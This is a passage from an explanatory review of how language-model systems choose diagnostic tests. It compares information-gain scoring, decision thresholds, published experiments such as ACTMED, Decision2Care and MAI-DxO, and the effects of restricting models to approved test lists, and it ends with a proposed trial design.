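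Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues prefer KL because, they argue, entropy can undervalue a test that overturns a confident mistake. In their example, an informative test might raise a patient's disease probability from 0.1 to 0.6. If every imagined result did so, entropy would rank the test below a useless one, while KL would give it 1.08 bits. But even a perfect test could provide only 0.47 bits here, so a coherent model could not produce that KL score. If the test instead raised the probability to 0.6 in about one patient in seven and lowered it to 0.02 in the rest, the average would be 0.1 and both measures would give 0.21 bits.

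In practice, however, KL gave higher accuracy than entropy on all three single-disease datasets, by up to seven percentage points. With coherent estimates, both measures would have given the same scores and led to the same choice of tests, so unless the difference is due to chance, it is a sign that the models' estimates were incoherent.

KL may have done better partly because it is less affected by a distortion that ACTMED's sampling instructions may introduce. They ask the model to imagine results both with and without the disease. Suppose half of the imagined results for test A came from sick patients, although only 30% of comparable patients are sick. The new probabilities would then average 0.34. The entropy measure would fall to 0.11 bits, but KL would stay at 0.16, close to the correct value.

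The ACTMED paper contains two errors that developers copying the method should avoid. In one example, the prior probability of kidney disease is 0.20, and it rises to 0.65 if creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) is high and to 0.22 if it is normal. These figures can't both be right, because the two possible results of a test can't both raise the probability. The pseudocode also swaps $q$ and $p$, which would give test A a score of 0.18 bits instead of 0.16.

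### How coherent are language models' probabilities?

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) point out in *BED-LLM* that a language model implies different probabilities depending on whether it starts from a hypothesis and predicts the data or starts from the data and estimates the hypothesis. ACTMED starts from the data. A developer could instead ask the model how likely each test result is with and without the disease, then calculate the new probabilities of disease by Bayes' rule. Weighted by how likely each result is, these probabilities would automatically average to the prior.

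Choudhury and colleagues generally prefer this approach, and their system improved success at the game of 20 Questions by 37 percentage points over ordinary prompting. They say the better order depends on whether the hypotheses or the answers are more complicated. The hypotheses are more complicated in 20 Questions, but the test result may be the more complicated part of a yes-or-no diagnosis, so their preference might not apply there.

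Changes in a model's confidence should not be predictable, and researchers have tested whether they are. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared models' confidence before and after reasoning about forecasts, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers. The models tended to move further towards their initial position. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found instead that five frontier models overreacted to new data when choosing laboratory experiments. Neither study concerned patients, and the direction of the error seems to depend on the task.

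In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models about clinical diagnosis, requesting a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. The models' decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that was missing from their stated probabilities, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) includes a pneumonia case with a reference probability of 25–42% before testing. The language model's median estimate was 72% before testing, 95% after a positive test and 25% after a negative one. These estimates are consistent with one another, but the first is much too high. The clinicians' median estimate before testing was even higher, at 80%.

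### Why a shorter list can help

If the probabilities are exact, restricting a model to approved tests cannot increase the expected information from the test it chooses. With noisy estimates, a restricted model can choose better tests than an unrestricted one, because the test with the highest score is often one whose score is too high by chance. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the usual name for this effect, the optimizer's curse, to Smith and Winkler (2006).

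The related winner's curse in auctions grows with the number of bidders. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit.

A rough calculation shows how this could affect the choice of diagnostic tests. Suppose a model's estimates of information gain have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits. Test A is really worth 0.16 bits, and the other tests are worth nothing. With ten useless tests, at least one scores higher than test A about 8% of the time. With 1,000, about the size of a hospital's laboratory menu, this happens about half the time. An approved list that removed most of the useless tests would be a clear improvement.

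The same errors would almost never obscure the value of test B, because its real gain of 0.52 bits is more than ten standard deviations above zero. Noise is therefore a good reason to exclude the many tests that are probably worthless, but not one that is probably much better than the alternatives.

Noise also inflates ACTMED's KL scores, because the scores cannot fall below zero and so errors do not cancel out. Suppose a test is useless, but the model's probability varies between 0.20 and 0.40 after the imagined results, from a prior of 0.30. The test scores 0.035 bits, over a fifth of test A's real gain, and averaging more samples would not remove the error. In the third round of the earlier hepatitis C example, the two highest scores were 0.020 for total protein and 0.019 for ALT. A different set of ten imagined results could easily have reversed their order.

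A list of approved tests may also help by favouring familiar ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that a model can be accurate overall and still greatly overestimate the value of the option it selects, because it tends to select options that errors from sparse data make look better than they are. Approved tests probably appear more often in the medical literature than unapproved ones, so a language model may estimate their value better. Tests for rare diseases are an exception, because some patients need them even though the model's training data may contain little about them.

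Developers could correct the tests' scores instead of shortening the list of tests. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) shows that always choosing the highest observed value can be far worse than the best method, and proposes subtracting a penalty that depends on how noisy each estimate is. However, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* that subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation can also do arbitrarily badly. Developers also need to know how noisy the estimates are to set these penalties, but not to use a restricted list.

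A shorter menu also saves computing time. ACTMED takes about 20 seconds to evaluate one test, so ten approved tests take a little over three minutes. The 1,259 tests on the Leuven menu would take about seven hours if the software evaluated them one after another, though it could evaluate many at once.

### When a result cannot change the treatment

Information gain does not measure how much a result matters. Benish notes that learning whether a patient with an even chance of survival has died provides one bit, the same as learning how a coin landed. A test is useful to a patient mainly if its result could change a decision.

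*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, builds test selection on this idea. Let $b$ be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $h$ the harm of treating someone who does not. Without further testing, treatment is worthwhile if $pb > (1-p)h$, or

$$p > \frac{h}{b+h}.$$

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the treatment threshold is 10%. The patient in the worked example, at 30%, should receive treatment. Test A provides 0.16 bits but has no decision value, because it would move the probability to 53% or 11% and the doctor should treat in either case. A negative result on test B would lower the probability to 2.3%, which would spare the patient the treatment.

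Pauker and Kassirer derive two limits for each test. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $x$ the harm of the test itself, these limits are

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{(1-c)h + x}{(1-c)h + sb}, \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \frac{ch - x}{ch + (1-s)b}.$$

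If the tests are harmless and $b = 9h$, test A is worth doing when the probability of disease before testing is between 4% and 28%, and test B when it is between 1.2% and 67%. If test B does a fifth as much harm as needless treatment, its range narrows to between 3.5% and 52%.

Two tests like A can be valuable together even if one alone is not. If both are negative, the probability falls from 30% to 3.4%, well below the treatment threshold. A program that rejected any test that could not change treatment by itself would never order the first. Clinical pathways can avoid this mistake because they specify sequences of tests.

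ACTMED's stopping rule uses a threshold of 50% for every disease. ACTMED recommends another test only if the expected shift is at least as large as moving a set fraction of the way from the current probability to 50%. The fractions Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tried included one half.

That threshold would be unsafe for pulmonary embolism. Bao and colleagues' patient had an initial estimated probability of 5%. Moving that estimate halfway to 50% corresponds to 0.39 bits, but a perfect test could provide only 0.29 bits on average. With coherent estimates, the rule would end the workup before the first test, although 5% is well above the 2% failure rate that the field accepts. A developer would have to lower the threshold for dangerous diseases, because an approved list would not correct the error.

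### Harm, delay and price

Researchers have used information as a substitute for benefit since they first applied information theory to diagnosis. According to *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement*, Good and Card wanted in 1971 to maximise the expected utility of the diagnostic process, accounting for the patient's condition and the costs. Because utilities are hard to estimate, they suggested using information measures instead, which they called "quasi-utilities".

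Current systems add costs back in different ways. ACTMED's formula divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost, though its experiments gave every test the same cost because realistic costs would have required expert input. The formula can rank tests differently depending on the currency unit, which should not affect a safe recommendation. For example, if test A costs $5 and test B costs $300, test A scores higher with prices in dollars (0.099 against 0.092) but lower with prices in cents (0.026 against 0.051).

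*The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) describes CuriosiTree, a system that subtracts a weighted cost from the information gain and stops when a fixed budget runs out. It would choose test B if the developer valued a bit of information at more than about $810. The weighting makes the trade-off between cost and information explicit, but someone has to decide what a bit is worth, and that value is higher when the suspected disease is dangerous.

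*EvoClinician* (2026) describes another score, which divides the entropy a result removes by the price of the test. This score uses the actual result, not the average over possible results, so a positive result on test A would make it negative even though the doctor's choice was reasonable.

A model could instead seek the greatest benefit within a limit on harm:

$$\max_{t \in T} V(t \mid K) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(t \mid K) \le h_{\max}.$$

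Here $V$ is the expected benefit of a test after allowing for delay and price, $h$ is its expected harm to this patient, $K$ is what the doctor knows about the patient, and $h_{\max}$ is the most harm the hospital will accept. "No test" is always an option, with a benefit and harm of zero.

A fixed list replaces $T$ with the approved tests and has no separate limit on harm. A list and a harm limit can each permit tests that the other blocks. For a patient with a severe allergy to contrast dye, a list of names would permit CT angiography, but a harm limit would block it. If test B were an unapproved analysis of blood already in the laboratory, the harm limit would permit it and the list would not. If test B were a biopsy with a serious risk of bleeding, both rules might block it.

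Unlike an approved list, the harm limit requires an estimate of each test's harm. If the language model makes these estimates, the optimizer's curse applies to them too, and the model will tend to pick tests whose harm it has underestimated. It could also overlook later harm, such as an operation for a harmless lump found incidentally on a whole-body scan. A guideline committee can consider such consequences in advance, using data from many patients.

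Hospitals could combine the two rules. Applying the harm limit to tests on the list would protect the patient with the allergy, but it would not recover the 0.365 bits lost by excluding test B. Allowing unlisted tests under a much stricter harm limit would recover that information if test B needed only stored blood. Both calculations assume that the doctor is asking about the right disease. The loss can be far greater if the list was built for the wrong one, as *What happens when the patient needs a test that is not on the list?* explains.

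## What have experiments shown about diagnostic accuracy?

The losses in the worked example are theoretical. To measure the real loss, researchers would have to run the same model on the same patients twice, once with a list of tests approved for the suspected condition and once without, and compare the final diagnoses. The experiments with ACTMED and Decision2Care did not do this, and neither did four others that tested how well language models choose tests. They still offer indirect evidence, because each limited the choice of tests, for example by number, price or what a hospital had on file.

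### Three tests for everyone, or three for each patient?

The ACTMED paper comes closest to testing an approved list. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues allowed each method only three test results per patient. ACTMED chose tests separately for each patient, while the method that imitates a guideline used the same set for every patient. A third method had the language model choose each next test, and a fourth picked tests at random. The same model then estimated the probability of disease from the results, so the methods differed only in their choice of tests.

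The experiments used four groups of patients: 157 people in a kidney disease dataset, 112 in a hepatitis C dataset (half of them healthy), 768 women of Pima Indian heritage in a diabetes dataset, and just over 100 exam-style cases covering many diseases. The table gives diagnostic accuracy with GPT-4o.

| Patients | ACTMED | Fixed set | Model simply asked | Random tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
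| Kidney disease | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Hepatitis C | 83.9% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 80.7% |
| Diabetes | 66.8% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 59.2% |
| Mixed cases | 74.6% | 72.3% | 68.1% | 64.0% | 71.9% |

The kidney results are little help in judging how to choose tests, since even randomly chosen tests were enough. In hepatitis C, ACTMED's lead of eight percentage points is about nine of the 112 patients. The reported spread of around one point is between five runs on the same patients, and a different 112 patients could have changed the result by more.

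The benefit seems largest for diabetes, but ACTMED was barely more accurate there than a program that always answered "no" would have been. Such a program would have been right for about 65% of the women, since the published error rates imply that about 35% had diabetes. Accuracy with the fixed set was well below 65%, because GPT-4o then diagnosed diabetes in nearly 80% of the women. ACTMED did better than the fixed set because it produced fewer false alarms, about 220 compared with 340. But it also missed more of the women who had diabetes, about 33 compared with 8, so a screening clinic might reasonably prefer the fixed set.

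The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids some of this difficulty. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher probability of disease than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff used for diagnosis. By this measure, ACTMED's lead shrinks in diabetes (0.803 against 0.781) but stays large in hepatitis C (0.917 against 0.799). In the mixed cases, the fixed set scored 0.838, higher than both ACTMED (0.791) and giving the model every test (0.805).

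The mixed cases are the most relevant to approved lists because the prompt for choosing the fixed set named the suspected diagnosis, which made the set specific to a condition. But the experiment may have favoured the fixed set in two ways. First, the researchers created a healthy counterpart for each patient by changing the results that pointed to the disease, so the tests most closely tied to the suspected disease were bound to distinguish patients from their counterparts. Second, the published prompt that ACTMED used to imagine test results in these cases says that the patient "may or may not have diabetes", whatever the suspected disease, apparently because someone copied it from the diabetes experiment. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the fixed set and ACTMED had practically the same AUC.

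ACTMED chooses tests in an unusual way, and the column for the model that was simply asked to choose is closer to how people use a chatbot. When GPT-4o chose each test this way, it did worse than with the fixed set in hepatitis C and the mixed cases, and about the same in diabetes. It tended to pick the same few tests for nearly everybody. GPT-4o-mini, however, did better than with its fixed set in hepatitis C (77.0% against 71.8%). Overall, these results offer little evidence that letting a model choose tests freely is enough to improve accuracy. ACTMED's gains came from its calculation, which a hospital could also apply to the tests on an approved list.

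These results don't show how much accuracy a model would lose if it were restricted to a real approved list. GPT-4o, rather than a guideline committee, chose the fixed set, and for hepatitis C it chose three routine liver tests: ALT, AST and bilirubin. Doctors diagnose hepatitis C with a test for antibodies to the virus, followed by a test for the virus's RNA, but the dataset contains neither. A real list would begin with those two tests, and a model that could order them should easily outperform both ACTMED and the fixed set. The experiment instead measured the value of tailoring tests to the patient when the best tests are unavailable.

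Diagnoses based on ACTMED's three tests were also more accurate than those based on the full set of results for every disease except kidney disease. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues suggest that irrelevant results mislead a language model, although extra results should not make a perfect reasoner less accurate. This gives some support to restricting tests, because a model that orders fewer tests has fewer results to misread. But the choice of tests matters, since the fixed set was about five points less accurate than the full set in hepatitis C and diabetes.

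Three experienced clinicians and two senior medical students also reviewed 90 of ACTMED's decisions each. They judged 94.5% of the test choices and resulting changes in risk clinically reasonable. They did not rate the fixed set, so nobody knows whether it would have scored lower. The clinicians also pointed out that real practice sometimes departs from calculations of expected information. Protocols may prescribe a particular test, such as PCR for COVID-19, and doctors routinely order some screening that seldom finds much, such as broad cancer panels. An approved list could preserve both habits. That seems sensible for PCR, but a calculation of expected information would tend to discourage the cancer panels.

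### Which tests changed the diagnosis in real emergency records?

Bao and colleagues used the records of 546 real emergency admissions covering 12 diseases, which makes their experiment much closer to hospital practice. Decision2Care, which picks tests from menus of what the hospital offers, diagnosed 86.5% of the patients correctly, averaged over five runs. They compared it with MIRA-v2, a version of the MIRA agent for hospitals' own computers. MIRA-v2 is less restricted because it writes its requests as text, and its accuracy was 86.1%, 89.9% or 91.7%, depending on which of three language models it used.

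The gap of up to five points should not be attributed to the menus alone, because the systems used different language models and received different information. Decision2Care read the recorded history, which for 164 patients included some information about their time in the emergency department, while MIRA-v2 had to question a simulated patient. More than half of Decision2Care's shortfall against the two more accurate versions came from cases of inflamed gallbladder, where most of its errors were diagnoses of gallstones without the inflammation. When the researchers kept the menus but substituted the general language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, accuracy for that disease rose from 77.7% to 87.8%. A closed catalogue therefore seems compatible with high accuracy, but it is a much weaker restriction than an approved list.

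To find which tests did most to reveal the diagnosis, Bao and colleagues also tracked the probability that the model gave to the patient's actual disease. In 1,009 of 2,730 work-ups over five runs, at least one action raised this probability by 20 percentage points or more. In 760 of those 1,009 (75.3%), the largest rise came with a test that the disease's guideline uses to make the diagnosis, such as CT for diverticulitis. An action picked at random from each of the same work-ups would be a guideline test about 30% of the time.

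The share varied between diseases. The largest rise came at a guideline test in all 45 of these work-ups for pulmonary embolism, but in only 104 of 179 for appendicitis. Some of the exceptions arose because the researchers did not count certain tests as guideline tests, such as the physical examination for any disease and CT for an inflamed gallbladder.

These results suggest that, for common emergencies, the tests in guidelines are mostly the informative ones, so a list containing them would keep most of the useful evidence. But the researchers used the guideline for the disease the patient actually had, whereas software with an approved list would have to use the suspected disease. Based on the history alone, the true disease ranked first in the differential diagnosis in only 71.4% of work-ups. In the other 28.6%, a list for the top-ranked disease could have left out an important test.

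The analysis is also partly circular, because the hospital's doctors presumably based many of the recorded diagnoses on these same tests. If a radiologist reports a clot, the doctors record a pulmonary embolism, and a model that reads the report will raise the probability of one. The 75.3% also covers only about a third of the work-ups. In the rest, no single action caused a large rise in the probability of the true disease, often because the history had already made it likely.

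Another analysis by Bao and colleagues is the nearest thing to switching a restriction on. They removed one kind of result from the completed record and had the same model diagnose the patient again:

| Results removed | Patients who had them | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase (pancreatic enzymes), all diseases | 152 | −9.9 points |
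| Lipase and amylase, pancreatitis only | 37 | −54.1 points |

Removing the routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The effect of omitting a test therefore depends heavily on the test. A list that mistakenly omitted the pancreatic enzymes would have severely harmed the diagnosis of pancreatitis, while one without routine blood tests would hardly have affected these diagnoses, though doctors also need those tests for treatment.

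A real restriction might reduce accuracy less, because the model in the experiment could not order a substitute for what the researchers had removed. A doctor who cannot order a CT scan, for example, may be able to get much of the same information from an ultrasound.

Extra results rarely made Decision2Care less accurate. In an average run, they changed the leading diagnosis from wrong to right in about 124 patients and from right to wrong in four. In ACTMED, by contrast, three well-chosen results often led to more accurate diagnoses than the full set. Decision2Care's evidence included scan reports, which can come close to stating the diagnosis, while ACTMED mostly used blood tests, which were less direct evidence. Limiting the number of results may help a model more when each result is ambiguous.

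### What happens when models can order openly?

The benchmark in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* has no list of permitted tests, so a model or doctor can request any test by name. It consists of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers, at Microsoft, also built MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps the differential diagnosis, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that are unlikely to help, and one checks the others' work.

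| Who chose the tests | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians' score is not a fair measure of doctors in general, because they were generalists working on cases that would normally go to specialists, they could not look anything up, and they saw only the 56 newest cases. Comparing o3 alone with o3 in the panel is more useful. The panel with a budget spent 70% less than o3 alone and was slightly more accurate, so a lot of o3's unrestricted testing was wasteful. Tighter budgets eventually reduced accuracy.

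An approved list would not necessarily have produced the same saving, because the panel did more than block tests. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and gave the wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the answer with a test for toxic alcohols, at a total cost of $795. A list for antibiotic poisoning might have blocked the MRI, but it would not have led o3 to ask about hand sanitiser.

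Every patient in the benchmark has a disease, usually a serious one, so the benchmark cannot measure how often unrestricted test ordering leads a model to diagnose disease in a healthy person. This is one of the harms that restricting tests might prevent.

### Can a model learn which tests to order?

Developers can also train a model to order tests efficiently. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, using the abdominal pain records that Hager and colleagues had assembled. In their system, LA-CDM, one agent proposes a diagnosis and rates its confidence, and another decides whether to order a test or stop. Training rewards the system for a correct final diagnosis and penalizes it in proportion to the price of the tests.

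LA-CDM's accuracy averaged 81.3% over the four diseases, with $1,296 of tests per patient. An untrained model using ReAct, a common prompting method, reached 74.9% with $1,480 of tests. A model trained to diagnose from the complete record reached 92.8%, but the tests in that record cost $3,793. Removing the price penalty raised LA-CDM's accuracy by only one percentage point and its test costs by about $130.

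LA-CDM could order only the tests in its dataset, which the prompt listed. If it chose any other test, the software prompted it to choose again. It had no separate list of tests for each condition, but it still learned to order an ultrasound in 64.9% of cases of suspected gallbladder inflammation and a CT scan in 85.1% of cases of suspected appendicitis, in line with guidelines. A model can evidently learn parts of a clinical pathway without instruction, at least from the records of doctors who presumably followed the pathway themselves.

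Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, worked with the same records but offered their model only three choices: a physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging. Their system, LDTL, learns from the gain

$$G = \log p(y \mid h, a) - \log p(y \mid h),$$

where $y$ is the correct diagnosis, $h$ is what the model already knows and $a$ is the result of the action. If a scan raises the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.90, $G$ is 1.10 with natural logarithms. If the blood tests raise it only to 0.45, their gain is 0.41, and the training pushes the model towards the scan. Unlike expected information gain, $G$ requires the real result and the true diagnosis, so the software can calculate it only in training.

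LDTL diagnosed 93.4% of patients correctly, close to the 94.2% for a trained model with the complete record. When the software picked among the three test categories at random, accuracy was 84.8%. Shen and colleagues compare their 93.4% with LA-CDM's 81.3%, but LA-CDM's figure is an average over diseases, not the share of all patients. Judging by another of its published scores, LA-CDM's accuracy over all patients was probably about 84%. LDTL's lead is still large, but the two systems used different base models, and one LDTL request covers a whole category of tests.

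In LDTL, training the model to interpret test results raised its accuracy with the complete record by 17 points, from 76.9% to 94.2%. Choosing test categories well instead of at random added only about nine points. A restriction on ordering mainly affects which tests are chosen, so it may not reduce errors in interpretation, the larger source of error.

In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let their model request any test instead of choosing from a list. They had stronger models work through 2,896 published case reports one test at a time. Software then discarded the parts in which the leading diagnosis moved further from the correct one, or in which the tests had little relevance to the diseases that the model added or dropped. The researchers trained a small model with eight billion parameters on the remaining 32,681 examples. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 74% on an existing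 benchmark, MedR-Bench, and from 46% to 69% on 300 hard cases of rare disease. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 reached 81% and 82%, respectively.

Before training, the small model had the highest precision of any model on MedR-Bench, with 59% of the tests it ordered matching the case report. But it ordered only 36% of the tests in the report (its recall), and its diagnoses were the least accurate. After training, its precision fell to 54% and its recall rose to 58%. On the hard cases, GPT-5.4 had the lowest precision of any model but the highest recall and accuracy.

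This is a bad sign for the restriction, which cannot raise recall. It does not prove that higher recall caused the better diagnoses, since the training could also have improved how the model interpreted results. An extra test may also have been reasonable even if the original doctors did not order it.

### The tests that the original doctors never ordered

Most of these experiments replay old cases, and an old case usually contains results only for the tests the original doctors ordered. When Decision2Care requested imaging, the record had a report for 72% of CT requests, 63% of ultrasound requests and 15% of MRI requests. When there was no report, the software could only reply that the result was unavailable. LA-CDM and MedAction have the same problem.

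A useful test can therefore look nearly worthless. In the worked example from the previous section, diagnostic accuracy was 73% with the approved test A and 91.5% with the unapproved test B. Suppose an unrestricted model always requests test B and uses test A when no result for B is available. If the original doctors ordered test B for 15% of patients, and those patients were typical, the model's accuracy in the replay would be 0.15 × 91.5% + 0.85 × 73%, or about 76%. Test B would appear to add about three percentage points when it actually adds 18.5.

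The error biases results in favour of the restriction. Doctors often follow guidelines, so approved tests are more likely to have results on file, and blocking the others has little effect if most of them would have returned nothing. A researcher could test a model on these records with and without an approved list, find almost no difference, and wrongly conclude that the list was harmless.

The patients who had an unusual test are not typical, either. Doctors tend to order an MRI when something about the patient suggests it will help, so the MRI results on file may make the test look more useful than it would be for everyone. The recorded diagnosis can also be wrong because doctors never ordered the test that would have revealed the disease, in which case a model would lose marks for correctly suspecting it.

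In early trials, the Microsoft team noticed that replying that a result was unavailable also hinted to models and doctors that their request was off the expected path, and discouraged other reasonable approaches. The team changed the software so that a language model would instead invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 responses, some real and some invented, flagged eight as possible problems but concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

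Invented results let a model explore, but they cannot establish how useful an unlisted test is, because the language model that writes them knows the final diagnosis. It may produce a textbook result where the real test would have been misleading, and if it does so often, unlisted tests will look more useful than they are. Replaying the real records tends to understate their usefulness.

The problem largely doesn't arise in ACTMED's datasets because they are small. The kidney data, for example, include only patients with no missing values. But a dataset in which every patient has had every test will rarely include expensive scans or unusual genetic tests, the tests an approved list is most likely to exclude. Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that their model could learn from records to skip unnecessary tests within doctors' usual practice, but not to discover a new strategy.

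### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could begin cheaply with leftover blood. A laboratory could run a wide panel of tests on stored samples from several hundred patients, regardless of what their doctors had suspected. The same model could then work through each case with and without an approved list, and receive a real result for every blood test it requested. For scans and biopsies, researchers would need a randomised trial.

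The trial should enrol people by symptom, such as breathlessness or abdominal pain, and include those who turn out to have nothing serious. Before it starts, a panel would list the approved tests for each condition and when each is appropriate. Two copies of the same model would then assess every patient. One could recommend any test in the hospital's catalogue, and the other only tests approved for the suspected conditions.

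Both copies would often recommend the same test, and those patients would provide no information about the restriction's effect. The software could therefore wait until the recommendations first differed and then randomly assign the patient to one copy for the rest of the work-up. The clinician would see only that copy's recommendations and could override them. The researchers would record each override but keep the patient in the assigned group, because clinicians would also override recommendations in a hospital that adopted the restriction.

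This design would need far fewer patients. Suppose the copies disagree about a fifth of patients, and accuracy for those patients is 75% without the list and 65% with it. If the copies are equally accurate for everyone else, the overall difference is only two points, for example 87% against 85%. A trial that randomised everybody would need about 4,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas one that randomised only the patients the copies disagreed about would need about 330 in each group, drawn from roughly 3,300.

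Doctors who did not know which copy of the software had advised on a patient would decide the correct diagnosis after perhaps three months of follow-up. Both groups would need the same follow-up, or a disease missed because of the list might never be discovered. The researchers should also count missed emergencies, injuries from tests, delays and operations for harmless findings, because a list could lower accuracy slightly and still prevent more harm than it caused. A third group, in which the software warned clinicians about unlisted tests without blocking them, would show whether a hospital needs to block them at all.

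## What happens when the patient needs a test that is not on the list?

A trial of that kind would report averages, but a missing test would harm only a few patients, perhaps badly. Bao and colleagues' patient with abdominal pain after gallbladder surgery could have been one of them. The history listed cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, as the reason for the operation, but Decision2Care still gave it a probability of 0.89 and gave the correct diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, 0.05. A chest CT later raised the probability of embolism from 0.45 to 0.96.

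The study's guideline tests for cholecystitis are ultrasound, MRI and a HIDA scan, which follows a radioactive tracer through the liver and bile ducts. We can infer that a hard restriction to those three tests would have blocked both the abdominal CT and the later chest CT that found the clot.

### When the first suspicion is wrong

Decision2Care's first suspected diagnosis, based on the history alone, was correct in 71.4% of work-ups. In the rest, the harm from restricting tests to a list for the suspected diagnosis would depend on what that incorrect diagnosis was.

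In 17.3% of work-ups, the model favoured none of the 12 diseases in the study, so the software would have had no list to apply. In another 10.5%, the model favoured a different disease of the same organ system. Some of these mistakes would be harmless. For example, the guideline tests for appendicitis and diverticulitis are the same three scans, so a model that confused the two diseases could still order any of them. But a model that mistook pancreatitis for cholecystitis could not order lipase or amylase, the blood tests that Decision2Care relied on to diagnose pancreatitis, because the cholecystitis list omits them.

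Only 0.7% of work-ups, about 19 of 2,730, began with a suspected disease in the wrong organ system, as the gallbladder patient's presumably did. The share would probably be higher in an ordinary emergency department, because every patient in the study had one of the 12 diseases and the model only had to choose among those and "other".

Bao and colleagues describe two more patients whose work-ups began with a confident but wrong diagnosis. In both cases, the list for the wrong disease would have allowed the test that revealed the right one. One patient had multiple sclerosis and a severe headache. The model gave bleeding around the brain a probability of 0.79, but an analysis of the spinal fluid showed meningitis. Guidelines include the same analysis as a test for bleeding. The other patient seemed to have pancreatitis until an ultrasound raised the probability of cholecystitis from 0.26 to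 0.97. Ultrasound is on the lists for both diseases.

### Patients who do not fit the lists

The probabilities in Decision2Care's differential diagnosis add up to 1, so when one disease becomes more likely the others must become less likely, even if the patient has two of them. An approved list based on these probabilities could therefore exclude needed tests too early. In one of the system's few confident errors, the recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis caused by gallstones. An ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the model diagnosed cholecystitis without ordering lipase or amylase. An approved list for cholecystitis would also have made those tests unavailable. A developer can instead ask for a separate yes-or-no probability for each disease, as ACTMED does, so that one can become more likely without making the others less likely.

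Guidelines for different diseases can also conflict. *Ways to improve guideline adherence in the emergency department* reports interviews on head injuries in which eight participants said that complex cases could be hard to match to a guideline. Five said that treating patients with several illnesses could lower adherence, since one guideline's recommendations sometimes contradicted another's. If one guideline supports a test and another advises against it, a combined list will permit the test, whether or not it is right for the patient.

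Other patients fall outside the guideline. The bowel obstruction guideline that Bao and colleagues used is for people who have never had abdominal surgery. Scar tissue from earlier surgery is the most common cause of a blocked small bowel, so software that followed the guideline literally would have no list of tests for many patients with this condition. The meningitis guideline they used covers only bacterial disease, so a list copied from it might leave out tests for viruses.

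A rare disease may have no guideline to copy, or it may have a good list that the software never opens because the model has not suggested the disease. Unusual symptoms can also keep the software from opening the right list for a common disease. The embolism list was sound in the gallbladder patient's case, but pain in the upper right abdomen did little to suggest an embolism. A list based on a guideline that has not been updated for 15 years can also omit the right test, even if the model suggests the correct disease.

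### Are doctors right to depart from guidelines?

Doctors already face these problems and often respond by departing from the guideline. If they are usually right to do so, a hard restriction would prevent many good decisions.

Clinicians' explanations suggest that they depart from guidelines for a mixture of good and doubtful reasons. *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria* reports a worldwide survey about a long-lasting itchy rash, in which 339 doctors (30%) did not follow a guideline or deviated from it. Of these, 43.9% said they relied more on their own experience, 29.8% found the guideline's approach too simple for the disease, and 8.2% said the guidelines were not revised often enough. *Clinicians' and Patients' Experiences and Perceptions*, a review on infections after surgery, found that staff deliberately departed from hospital guidelines that were out of date or lacked detail,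 and that many doctors and nurses did not know which guideline to follow.

Doctors sometimes deviate from guidelines because of a sincere but mistaken belief. *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines* examined drug treatment for diabetes and heart disease, where care fell short of the guidelines on about a sixth of the quality measures. Doctors most often deviated because they wrongly believed the drug was unnecessary. A restriction on tests would not correct that error, because it is an omission.

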